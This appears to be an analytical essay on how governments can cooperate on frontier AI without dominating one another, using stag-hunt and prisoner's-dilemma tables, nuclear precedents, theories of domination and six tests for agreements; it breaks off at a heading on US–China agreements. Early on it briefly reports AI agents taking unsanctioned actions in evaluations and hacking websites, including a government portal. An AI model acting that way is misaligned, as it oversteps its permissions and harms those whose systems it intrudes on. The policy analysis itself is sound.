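# How governments can cooperate on AI without gaining control over one another

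## Why governments want to cooperate on AI, and why they hesitate

International cooperation on artificial intelligence includes the agreements, common rules and joint bodies through which governments try to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Frontier AI is a dual-use technology, like uranium enrichment, and the same system often has both civilian and military uses. Governments have met at AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and several have founded institutes to test the models. Yet *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many of these efforts rest on voluntary promises or broad principles.

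Frontier AI depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so lawmakers use training compute as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a category of "systemic risk", while the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set thresholds for oversight ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Compute also appeals to treaty drafters because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they come from a concentrated supply chain whose sellers can withhold them. But compute is a rough measure of capability, and any threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

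Very few countries hold these things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether any developer headquartered in each jurisdiction had trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a frontier threshold taken from Californian law. Even France and Canada, home to Mistral and Cohere, have no developer that meets it. Such states are middle powers. They have economic or diplomatic weight but must govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Only 22 percent of the AI provisions in the twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The United States, by contrast, can deny chips to its main rival. Its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China,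 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

AI poses three dangers that cross borders no matter who owns the models. The first is accidents, including the loss of human control. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in ten evaluation runs, as Schwab and colleagues report. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. This meant an American company's software had intruded on a government that had no authority over how the company trained it. The second danger is misuse. The newest models can give meaningful help with biological and chemical weapons, and they have offensive cyber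 skills. The third is a race that makes both of these worse. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), pointed out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed weaker safeguards if competitors dropped theirs. He also warned that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

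National laws can address only part of this, because harm crosses borders and the chip supply chain runs through many countries. A government that regulates alone may also fear letting others take the lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, although his government had just agreed to a dialogue with China on AI risks. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had said a day earlier that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk".

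Some analysts doubt that slowing down would be safer. In her chapter of the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest while nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that fast, open development would shorten this period. Her argument depends on openness, but a state that hopes to win has good reason to hide its progress. A fast race in secret would combine the risks of speed with continued uncertainty about rivals.

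### Two ways for a bargain to fail

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game. Both states do best if both restrain, and neither gains by cheating on a partner that keeps its word, since cheating yields 3 and restraint yields 4. But a state that restrains alone gets 0, so if A expects B to race, A should race too. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure its rival will restrain will therefore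 race, even though it would much prefer the agreement, and even if the rival is sincere. Good evidence about the rival would be enough to give it the assurance it lacks.

Now let racing alone pay 5 instead of 3.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every level of confidence. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint does better by breaking the bargain, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. Evidence of the rival's restraint is not enough to change this. A government must also expect to lose more than 1 if it cheats, so if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2.

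Penalties do not remove the need for assurance, though. An expected penalty of 2 for racing alone lowers that payoff from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the stag hunt, but A must still be two-thirds sure that B will cooperate. Raising the expected penalty to 3 lowers the confidence A needs to one half. Inspection provides assurance by informing the honest party, and it also makes cheating less profitable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that effective checks on AI reduce the gain from defecting because they keep a defector from building a large lead.

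Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes as in the stag hunt, with mutual restraint above racing while the other side holds back, arguing that a race also endangers the winner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at the prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by the intensity of the rivalry, so any state that pauses for safety loses ground. The formula omits the danger of an AI disaster, and the result depends heavily on that omission. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what leaders believe about the risks, and those beliefs can change with the next incident.

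The answer may also vary with the subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, compares capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. It treats standard-setting as a coordination problem, and in some versions everybody wants a common rule but each party prefers its own. If that is roughly right, two states could agree on how to test models long before they could agree to stop building them.

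Neither table covers the case in which both sides do better by racing than by holding back. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each for a round in which both act unsafely, but only 1 each when both act safely. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not ruin them. If the risk of ruin is below about 13 percent, both do better by racing and have no reason to agree on restraint. A government that thinks the danger is small may see its position this way, and neither inspectors nor penalties will persuade it to negotiate.

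### The price of assurance and of penalties

For governments that do want an agreement, both remedies have a drawback that the numbers don't include. To assure A, B must let A see what B is doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that real checks on an AI model would probably expose its algorithms, its training data and how a state uses it. An inspector who learns all this can tell whether B is keeping the agreement, but also where B's armed forces are weak and what its companies know.

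Penalties give states power over one another more directly. Someone has to be able to hurt B, and someone has to decide whether B has cheated. A state that can cut off a rival's chips for breaching the treaty can also threaten to do so in a dispute about tariffs. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the same volume, observes that a state can reassure its rivals by being vulnerable to punishment, provided they believe they could do it enough harm. That reassurance comes from the rivals' power over the state. The tables also include only two players, but an agreement between A and B may bind all the states that had no part in it, or leave them exposed.

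Governments and researchers have proposed or tried seven broad kinds of arrangement, here in rough order of how much power they hand over:

- **Shared safety standards:** a common requirement or test that binds its authors as well as those who adopt it.
- **Inspection:** access for outsiders to check that each party keeps its word.
- **Supply conditions:** terms that a seller of chips, models or fuel attaches to the sale.
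- **Two-class treaties:** rules that allow some members what they forbid to others.
- **Equal limits:** one ceiling for all parties, or a fixed ratio between them.
- **Mutual vetoes:** a right to block, or a technical power to switch off, certain AI activities of the others.
- **Joint ownership:** a common authority that itself holds the most dangerous technology.

### What the nuclear comparison can and cannot show

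None of these has a long record in AI, so the evidence has to come from older technologies, especially nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual reasons for the comparison are that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale.

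AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of arms, because it is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. States controlled nuclear work from early on, but private companies lead in AI, so a government that signs an AI treaty must also be able to make its own firms comply. Software is hard to detect and changes faster than institutions do. AI has also not produced the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima, and the speeches of November 2026 suggest that this has not changed.

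States have managed to regulate nuclear and chemical technology even though both have civilian and military uses, so dual use alone does not prevent cooperation. Vaynman and Volpe focus on whether an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and on how much else an inspector would see while checking. Warships and military aircraft are easy to tell from their civilian counterparts. Nuclear plants are largely separate from other military activity, so a visit to a power station reveals little about an army. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and inspecting it could expose much else, so Vaynman and Volpe call it a "dead zone" for arms control. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating naval or nuclear successes as models for AI.

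Their pessimism applies most strongly to inspecting the models themselves. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks the problem could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if the parties prepare early and check hardware instead of software. The comparison between chips and uranium is limited, though, because chips give off no radiation and a trained model, once released, can be copied without the chips that trained it.

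Failed precedents can be stronger evidence about AI than successful ones. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American scheme of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The lesson about locked-in advantage applies to AI despite its differences from nuclear technology, and if anything those differences strengthen it. The Baruch Plan failed even though nuclear facilities were visible and alarm was widespread, so there is little reason to expect a similar plan to do better for AI, where neither is true. A plan that succeeded under those easier conditions would be much weaker evidence that one for AI could succeed. Hatz adds that the bold plans of the 1940s make it respectable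 to discuss equally bold ones now, which is true but isn't evidence that they would work.

Nobody can say what a better-drafted plan would have achieved in 1946. The review's sample is also skewed, because Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI from a nuclear case or theory. The 43 works therefore come largely from people who already thought the comparison worth making, so their agreement on a lesson is weaker evidence than it may appear.

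## When cooperation becomes control

American negotiators presented the Baruch Plan as cooperation, and the Soviet government saw it as a bid for dominance. Both may have been right, because an arrangement can be both. Cooperation and control each need a definition before we can say where an AI agreement turns from one into the other.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gave political scientists their usual definition of cooperation. Governments cooperate when their policies would otherwise conflict and they adjust their behaviour to what others want, or are likely to want, until each regards the others' policies as helping it towards its own goals. If nobody tries to adjust, Keohane calls the result discord. He contrasts cooperation with harmony, in which each government pursues its own interests without considering the others, and its policies happen to help them anyway. Suppose two governments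 each make their AI companies guard their models against theft, purely for commercial reasons. Each country is then also safer from terrorists who might have stolen the other's models, even though the governments never negotiated.

Keohane allows many routes from discord to cooperation. Governments may bargain, one may quietly defer to another, or one may present another with a fait accompli. Threats count as well as promises, and the gains need not be equal. He even insists that "hegemonic cooperation", in which a dominant state maintains an order that others follow, is not a contradiction. Some later theorists want a narrower definition that covers only explicit agreements, or only cases in which each side at least intends not to obstruct the other. A lopsided treaty signed under pressure could still meet either definition. Cooperation in this sense means that states have adjusted to one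 another, regardless of which state adjusted most or what the others can do to it afterwards.

### Rules and mercy

Wood's *Republican International Relations* quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's original definition of domination. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "Capacity" means that the power counts even if nobody uses it. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference, but he still has a master and will plan his days around the master's moods. "Arbitrary" means that nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests.

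It follows that interference and domination can each occur without the other. A treaty might allow an international panel to close a data centre for a month if inspectors find a training run above the agreed limit. That would be a heavy interference, but the host state would have agreed to the limit, know what evidence the panel needs and be able to appeal. It would be subject to a rule rather than to another state's discretion. By contrast, a chip supplier that could cut off a customer for any reason dominates that customer even if it never does so. The customer's ministers will wonder how the supplier might react before they decide anything important.

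Control is the power to interfere in another state's choices at will, without rules, review or means of challenge that the other state can rely on. Such protections are hard to secure because no world police force can make a powerful state obey a ruling. A weaker state cannot rely on a promise of restraint that the stronger side can withdraw. A procedure that the stronger side cannot stop on its own is more reliable, even if that side could defy the outcome, because open defiance has consequences. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two, so control is a matter of degree.

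Pettit developed his account for people living under a government. Gädeke (2016) points out that when he extends it to states, only representative states, those "fit to speak for their people", have a valid claim against domination. Oppressive or ineffective states have none in their own right. She compares this with John Rawls's liberal theory, which also divides states into full members of the international community and the rest, and she challenges the division. For AI agreements there is a practical reason to side with her. An agreement on frontier AI without China would exclude one of the two main developers, and no Chinese government will accept inspectors if it has no standing to complain about them. People who live under an oppressive government also suffer when a foreign power can shut down their hospitals' software, and they have even less say over this than their rulers do.

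Governments often object to AI treaties in the name of sovereignty, a word with several meanings. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, apply four of them to AI:

- the ability to regulate what crosses a border, such as data
- effective authority at home
- the exclusion of outsiders from authority inside the territory
- recognition by other states

An inspection treaty limits a government's power to exclude outsiders, but it doesn't affect the state's recognition by other states. Recognised states can sign treaties, and a government may reasonably use that ability to give up some of its power to exclude. It has a much stronger complaint if the treaty lets a rival decide alone when the inspectors come and what they may see.

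### Three directions of control

Cooperation can let a strong state control its weaker partners, members of an agreement control one another, or the members control everyone else. A hypothetical case shows how each might look in AI.

A state with frontier AI companies offers ten smaller states cheap use of a model that they soon use to run their hospitals and tax offices. In return, they adopt its safety rules, which its own companies need not follow at home. The contract lets the supplier suspend access "for security reasons", and the supplier alone decides what counts as one. One partner then proposes a tax on foreign technology companies. An official of the supplier mentions that the partner's access is due for review, and the partner drops the tax even though the supplier has not suspended anything.

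Yew and colleagues compare AI suppliers' deals with the concessions that gave American and European oil companies exclusive land rights in the Middle East during the twentieth century. Host governments signed those contracts, but the concessions weakened their authority over their own territory. Yew and colleagues warn that governments buying "sovereign" clouds and models from AI companies may expose themselves to a similar loss of authority. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to extract a local resource and AI companies bring their product with them. That difference may leave AI customers worse off, because a government could eventually nationalise its oil, but one that seized a data centre would still need the supplier's next chips and the next version of the model.

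Dependence alone isn't control, however, or every state would be under control from several sides. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, note that the United States buys critical minerals abroad for its chips, that China relies on American semiconductor technology and that the EU relies on American cloud companies. They treat a country's openness to foreign AI as a quantity *O*, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full involvement in international networks. The benefit is *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grows more slowly as openness rises, and the cost of exposure is *pO*. If the government gives openness a weight of 1 − α and risk a weight of λ, it does best where one more step of openness adds as much benefit as cost:

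(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*, so *O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

If, purely for illustration, (1 − α)*g* = 1, *k* = 4 and λ*p* = 2, the best level of openness is 0.25. Singh and Sengupta take *p* as given, but it surely depends on what a supplier is free to do with its position. If enforceable limits on suspension halved λ*p* to 1, the best level would rise to 0.75. A supplier that accepts such limits may therefore win more partners for its safety rules, so limits on control can benefit the stronger party too.

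In a hypothetical inspection pact, two rival governments agree to cap training compute. Each may inspect any of the other's data centres at any time without giving a reason, and each may leave on six months' notice. One sends inspectors to the other's largest site the week the company there is due to launch a product, and work stops for four days. A month later, the other government does the same. Neither has broken the treaty, and neither is weaker than the other, but each now uses a safety measure to gain a commercial advantage. This is mutual control, in which members hold more power over one another than the agreed purpose needs.

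**The two-power ceiling.** The same rivals later get on better and set a worldwide ceiling on model size. The ceiling is just below the size of their own largest models, which they exempt, and they tell chip makers to refuse bigger orders from anyone else. A third state wants to train a model for languages that both powers have neglected, but it has no part in the decision and no way to appeal. The result is a condominium, joint rule by two or more powers over matters that also concern states with no say. Better relations between the two powers have left the third state worse off, because it can no longer turn to one of them for help against the other.

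### What a signature proves

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber (1999) argues in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* that a state may rationally join an arrangement that it fully expects to leave it worse off than before the arrangement existed. This happens when others can proceed without that state and still gain, an ability Gruber calls go-it-alone power. A state's decision to join therefore doesn't show that it expects to benefit, though governments usually defend lopsided agreements by pointing out that everybody signed them.

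Suppose states A and B produce most of the world's AI chips and are considering forming a bloc that sells only to states that adopt its testing rules. State C has been buying chips freely. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | A and B together | C |
|---|---|---|
| **No bloc (the status quo)** | 4 | 5 |
| **Bloc without C** | 6 | 2 |
| **Bloc with C** | 7 | 3 |

A and B gain from the bloc whether or not C joins, so they form it. C then gets 3 if it joins and 2 if it stays out, so it joins. Although nobody has threatened C, it ends up 2 worse off than it was before the bloc formed. C would have preferred no bloc at all, but A and B had removed that option before anyone asked C to sign.

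A, B and C could have reached a bargain that suited them all. The total is 10 with C inside the bloc, against 9 in the status quo, so A and B could have given C 2.5 and left both sides half a point better off. But they had no reason to do so. If the bloc without C had been worth only 3 to them, they would have needed C's agreement and had to compensate it. The fairness of the terms therefore depends heavily on whether the stronger governments need the weaker ones.

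Gruber (2004) argues in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* that Italy and Britain joined the European Monetary System because France and Germany could have set it up without them, and the old floating exchange rates were no longer available. In his account, the system's architects were able to "remove that status quo from the set of feasible alternatives". Gruber (1999) makes a similar claim about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*. He argues that Mexico and Canada intensely disliked the agreement but joined, without being bullied, to avoid falling behind.

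How well these cases support the theory depends on what the governments really preferred, which is hard to establish. A minister who wants a trade deal but faces angry farmers has good reason to say that the country had no choice. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, praises Gruber's insights into why states join such institutions but disputes his explanation of why the institutions have grown in number and strength. The argument here needs only the narrow claim that a signature shows only that joining was better than staying outside on the day of signing. That claim follows from the logic of the table alone.

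Losing a preferred status quo also doesn't prove that the new arrangement is unfair. C may have been earning its 5 by hosting training runs that no other country would allow, while its neighbours bore part of the risk, and ending that would not be unjust. A state in C's position can complain of unfairness only if it was entitled to what it lost. A state that only wanted to buy chips on the same terms as everyone else has a better claim than one that sold exemptions from safety rules.

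Gruber also argues that the states that least mind having no agreement have the most influence over the design of one. In AI, a government that rejects "globalist regulation" can wait, while one that sees an "enormous risk" in the lack of rules will make concessions to get them. The middle powers that most want an agreement are therefore likely to have the least influence over its terms.

### Does every agreement that works become control?

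Sceptics of AI treaties can put their case in four steps:

1. A rule between rivals holds only if the parties can detect breaches and answer them.
2. Detection and response give the parties power over each other.
3. The parties will use this power for other ends when that pays.
4. So every effective agreement becomes mutual control.

Keohane partly supports the opening claim, citing studies of international crises, game experiments and simulations in which strategies that included threats and punishments achieved more cooperation than persuasion and good example alone. But these studies don't show that cooperation requires punishment, and some rules need none because nobody gains by breaking them. Once most laboratories report their safety tests in one format, for example, a laboratory that chooses another mainly makes its own results harder to compare. This objection holds for standards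 that solve a coordination problem, but not for limits on capability, where a secret breach could bring a large advantage. Even if both sides prefer mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, each needs evidence that the other is holding back.

Detecting and responding to breaches can give states power over one another, though some responses limit this. The simplest is for A to exceed the ceiling when B does. A could have done that before the treaty, so it gains no new power over B. But matching a breach is a poor remedy when the danger is an accident that becomes more likely with every additional racer. The parties will therefore look for penalties that hurt only the offender, and those do give them new power. States could also hand the response to an agent that acts only if a vote passes a threshold agreed in advance. No single member would then be in charge, but the agent would still depend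 on whoever pays and appoints it. Inspectors would also keep what they learned about the inspected state, whatever the voting rule.

The prediction that states will abuse their position holds only if they gain more from it than they lose, and often they won't. Keohane argues that international regimes, the sets of rules and expectations that govern an area of world politics, are harder to create than to maintain, and that governments value them partly for this reason. A state that abuses its position risks losing something it would struggle to rebuild. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to a state, and the state values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. If abuse ends the agreement from next year, the state loses *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, or *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. If *d* is 0.8, the loss is 4, so the state would benefit only if it gained more than 4 from the abuse. If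 *d* is 0.5, the loss is only 1, and a modest trade concession might be enough to outweigh it.

This calculation is less reassuring for AI than for most subjects. A government that expects a decisive lead within a few years places little value on the later years of an agreement, so its *d* is low. Elections can also lower *d*. And on Pettit's account, power can be control even if nobody abuses it. A favourable calculation protects the weaker side only until the numbers change, which that side cannot prevent. It needs checks that would still hold if the stronger side came to benefit from abusing its power.

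The conclusion doesn't follow from the other three steps, because the argument treats power as if it were control. All effective enforcement involves power. It becomes control only when the holder can use it at will, and mutual control only when it also goes beyond what the safety purpose requires. A panel that can order only one kind of remedy, on published evidence and subject to appeal, has power without control. Without an agreement, the United States can already deny chips to China, and no treaty limits when it may do so. An agreement that confined such denials to proven breaches would reduce the control that one state has over another.

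The sceptics still have good reason to question who would accept this. A state gives up most when it lets others review a power it already has, and the most powerful states have the most to give up. The four steps describe a likely outcome when cheating brings large gains, penalties reach far beyond AI and governments do not look far ahead, but they are not a general law. Limits on frontier development could easily meet all these conditions, while shared testing methods meet hardly any.

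### The case for a dominant power

Some writers accept the sceptics' conclusion but are not troubled by it. They think any international order needs somebody strong enough to maintain it, even if that means some dominance. Carnegie Council's *Every Nation For Itself* presents political analyst Ian Bremmer's argument that today's global problems call for a dominant power able to "enforce compromise". Without one, he argues, many countries can block action but none can bring it about. He considers the G7 out of date and the G20 too unwieldy.

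The argument has some force for AI. If frontier systems could cause a catastrophe soon, a rule that one powerful state imposes this year may save more lives than a fair treaty that takes ten years to negotiate. Freedom from domination is one good among several, and a small state might sensibly accept a subordinate position in exchange for a safer world. Keohane, who argues that states can cooperate without a hegemon, concedes that American hegemony played a large part in creating the economic regimes that followed the Second World War. His optimism rests mostly on regimes being much easier to maintain than to create. AI has few binding international rules to maintain, so governments still face the harder task of creating them.

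But the defence assumes that a hegemon is available and willing. Keohane observes that the two modern powers that could be called hegemons, Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945, had each won a world conflict. A lead in AI might produce a third hegemon without a war, but only through the race that an agreement is supposed to prevent. For now the United States has a strong rival and opposes global rules. Bremmer's argument may explain why AI governance is weak without offering a way to improve it.

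Dominance is also hard to sustain. In *The Cooptation Dilemma*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024) argue that a hegemon wins followers by including them in its institutions, but the more it includes them, the less it can control what those institutions do. They use this trade-off to explain why the United States now contests the inclusive trade institutions it helped set up and is moving towards more exclusive ones. Followers that gave up alternatives for the sake of the order are then left exposed. A small state considering joining an American or Chinese AI order should ask how it would fare after the leader lost interest.

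A state's dominance may be easier to excuse when an international order begins than afterwards. A strong state can start something that others could not, but this does not entitle it to terms that keep it strong. International regimes tend to outlast the conditions that produced them, so their founding terms can preserve a state's lead long after it has stopped providing the order that justified that lead. A lead that the rules preserve or widen is entrenched dominance.

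### Six tests

The following questions can separate an agreement that constrains states from one that puts some of them at the mercy of others.

1. **Who writes the rules?** Gruber's reasoning shows that a state can sign terms it had no hand in, and lose by them. It needs a say while the terms are still open, including the option of having no agreement.
2. **Do the rules bind their authors?** A government that must live under its own rule has a reason to keep the rule reasonable. Exemptions for existing models or for the author's own companies remove that reason.
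3. **Is the power confined to its purpose?** Inspectors who may look only for breaches of a compute ceiling have less to trade on than inspectors who may look at everything. A penalty confined to AI does less harm elsewhere than one that reaches hospitals.
4. **Can a state contest the use of the power?** This is the nearest thing to Pettit's own test. There must be somebody to appeal to whom the powerful party does not control.
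5. **Can a member leave at bearable cost?** A right to withdraw is worth little if withdrawal leads to exclusion and not back to the old status quo, as it would for C.
6. **Does the arrangement widen the gap between members?** Keohane notes that governments may turn down a deal that benefits them if it benefits others more. Under an arrangement that widens the gap, the weaker side also becomes less able to insist on the other five.

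Applied to the invented cases, they give these answers:

| | Access deal | Inspection pact | Two-power ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules?** | The supplier | Both rivals | The two powers |
| **Do they bind their authors?** | No | Yes | Only for new models |
| **Is the power confined to its purpose?** | No | No | No, it also protects a lead |
| **Can a state contest its use?** | No | No | Outsiders cannot |
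| **Can a member leave at bearable cost?** | No, its hospitals depend on the model | Yes | Outsiders never joined, so they cannot leave |
| **Does it widen the gap?** | Probably | No | Yes, between the two and the rest |

The inspection pact does best, and better drafting could fix much of what is wrong with it. The rivals could require a stated reason for each visit, limit the number of visits and let a neutral panel hear complaints. The access deal would need a different contract and probably a second supplier. The two-power ceiling would look fair if judged only by how the two powers treat each other, so the tests have to cover states outside an agreement as well as its members.

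Adding up the answers would give a misleading score, because the tests can conflict with the purpose of an agreement. If inspectors must give a reason and two weeks' notice, a state that is cheating has two weeks to move its chips. If any member can leave easily, the others lose some of the assurance that keeps them from racing. Some loss on these tests may be worth accepting for a rule that prevents a disaster, but the states that would bear the loss should help decide whether to accept it.

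## Shared safety standards and who writes them

Two governments can agree on how to test an AI model without either gaining the right to enter the other's laboratories or cut off its chips. Shared safety standards therefore hand over less power than any other arrangement on the list. A standard usually has four parts:

- **Common terms**, so that "frontier model" or "loss of control" means the same thing in both countries.
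- **Risk classes**, which sort models by their abilities or their training compute and attach duties to each class.
- **Test methods**, which fix how a laboratory measures a dangerous ability.
- **Incident reports**, in which a company or government tells others what went wrong, in an agreed form and within an agreed time.

Small differences in test methods can produce large differences in results. Suppose a model completes a dangerous hacking task in 5 percent of its attempts. One laboratory measures how often it succeeds on a single attempt and reports 5 percent. Another measures how often it succeeds at least once in twenty attempts. If the attempts are independent, that laboratory reports 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. Both laboratories are honest, but a minister who reads their reports will think they tested very different models. A rule that fixes the number of attempts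 removes the confusion and takes little effort for either laboratory to follow.

A shared standard gives governments little control over one another, because each applies it to its own companies and no outsider supplies anything it could withhold. But because each government applies the standard itself, the standard alone doesn't let a government check whether its rival's reports are true. It can prevent misunderstandings between states willing to be honest, but a state that suspects cheating will still want inspections.

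A standard can even reduce the power someone already holds. In the early years of radio, the Marconi company's operators refused to exchange messages with ships that carried competitors' equipment. Germany, whose own manufacturers were losing business, called a conference in 1903. The convention that followed in 1906 required coastal stations to exchange messages with ships whatever system they used. This reduced Marconi's control over radio communication without giving any government control of another's network.

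### The contest over which standard

Standards can produce losers, as the Marconi case did, and the political scientist Stephen Krasner built a theory on this. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he argued that scholars of cooperation had concentrated on how states reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no state can do better without another doing worse. In communications, he thought, states fought mainly over which point on that frontier to choose.

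Suppose A and B have each developed a safety test. Both would gain from using the same test, but each prefers its own. The numbers are illustrative, and A's result is listed first.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's test** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Once both have adopted A's test, B has no reason to cheat, since going back to its own would cut its result from 3 to 1. The agreement therefore needs no penalties, although B gets less from it than A does. The difficulty is in choosing the test. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will insist on its own test. Holding out is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q* to A, or 5 − 4*q*, and giving way is worth 3*q*. A should give way only if *q* is above five-sevenths, about 71 percent. B reasons the same way. If neither thinks the other is that likely to insist, both hold out and get 1 each.

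In Krasner's account, powerful states can decide such contests by choosing who takes part, by moving first or by changing the other side's payoffs. In AI, a government can do the first by inviting only its allies to draft a test. It can do the second by publishing the test early, so that its companies build their procedures around it and can credibly refuse to change. It can do the third by closing its market to models that have not passed, which makes B's own test worth less to B.

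Weaker states sometimes win concessions. In the 1980s, developing countries used their votes in the International Telecommunication Union, where each member has one vote, to press for a share of the positions that communications satellites occupy above the equator. A 1988 plan guaranteed every country at least one position. Wealthy states needed the others' consent to get the orderly system they wanted. Middle powers have less to bargain with in AI, because a frontier laboratory can train a model without their agreement, though it may later want to sell them the model.

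In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner measures a state's regulatory power by the size of its internal market. He expects one harmonised standard when the great powers agree and smaller states have no strong objection. If smaller states do object, the great powers write the rules in a club and press other states to adopt them. If the great powers disagree, they promote rival standards and compete for followers. If smaller states are also opposed, the great powers sign sham standards that nobody enforces.

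The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 2000 the task force published a blacklist of fifteen jurisdictions, none of them members. Banks treated customers from those places with more suspicion, and by 2006 the list was empty because the governments had changed their laws. The rules may well have been good, but the listed countries had not helped write them, and following the task force's technical recommendations had become a condition of normal access to the world's banks. A club of frontier AI states could use a safety test to put the same kind of pressure on non-members.

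### How a test can favour its author

A government can protect its lead with a rule that looks fair. Suppose A's largest company has trained a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and A proposes that from next year, anyone who trains a model of that size must first spend $300 million on security against foreign spies. The company has already spent that much for its own reasons, so the rule requires nothing new of it. A company in B that reaches the same size two years later must find $300 million before it can start training.

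But B's complaint is weaker than it sounds. A paid for its own security, and a stolen model is dangerous whichever country loses it. B would have a much better case if A exempted the model it already had or failed to update the threshold as algorithms improved. A threshold based on what models can do, with a set date for revising it, would address most of that stronger complaint.

Some tests favour their author because nobody else can run them. To test whether a model gives away the design of a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are secret. Anthropic has worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that maintains the country's warheads. Most governments have no such agency and could not check its findings. They could send their companies' models to the United States for testing, but the American government would then learn what those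 models can do. The skills needed to test for other dangers, such as hacking, are more widespread, so a shared test is easier to run in several countries.

Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a full set of tests costs $10 million per model, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05 percent of its revenue to test one model, while a company with revenue of $40 million spends 25 percent. Exempting small companies would solve this only if they could not build dangerous models, and that becomes less true as algorithms improve. Governments could instead keep the testing requirement for all companies and share the cost by funding a testing centre open to developers from any participating country.

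A standard becomes closer to compulsory when companies must meet it to enter a market. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, so it can change what an American laboratory does. The EU has this influence without a frontier developer of its own, which supports Drezner's emphasis on markets. A state is entitled to refuse a product that it thinks is unsafe. Its case for refusal is weaker if its test also requires something unrelated to safety, such as the use of local data centres, or if only its own companies can get a certificate in reasonable time.

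### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

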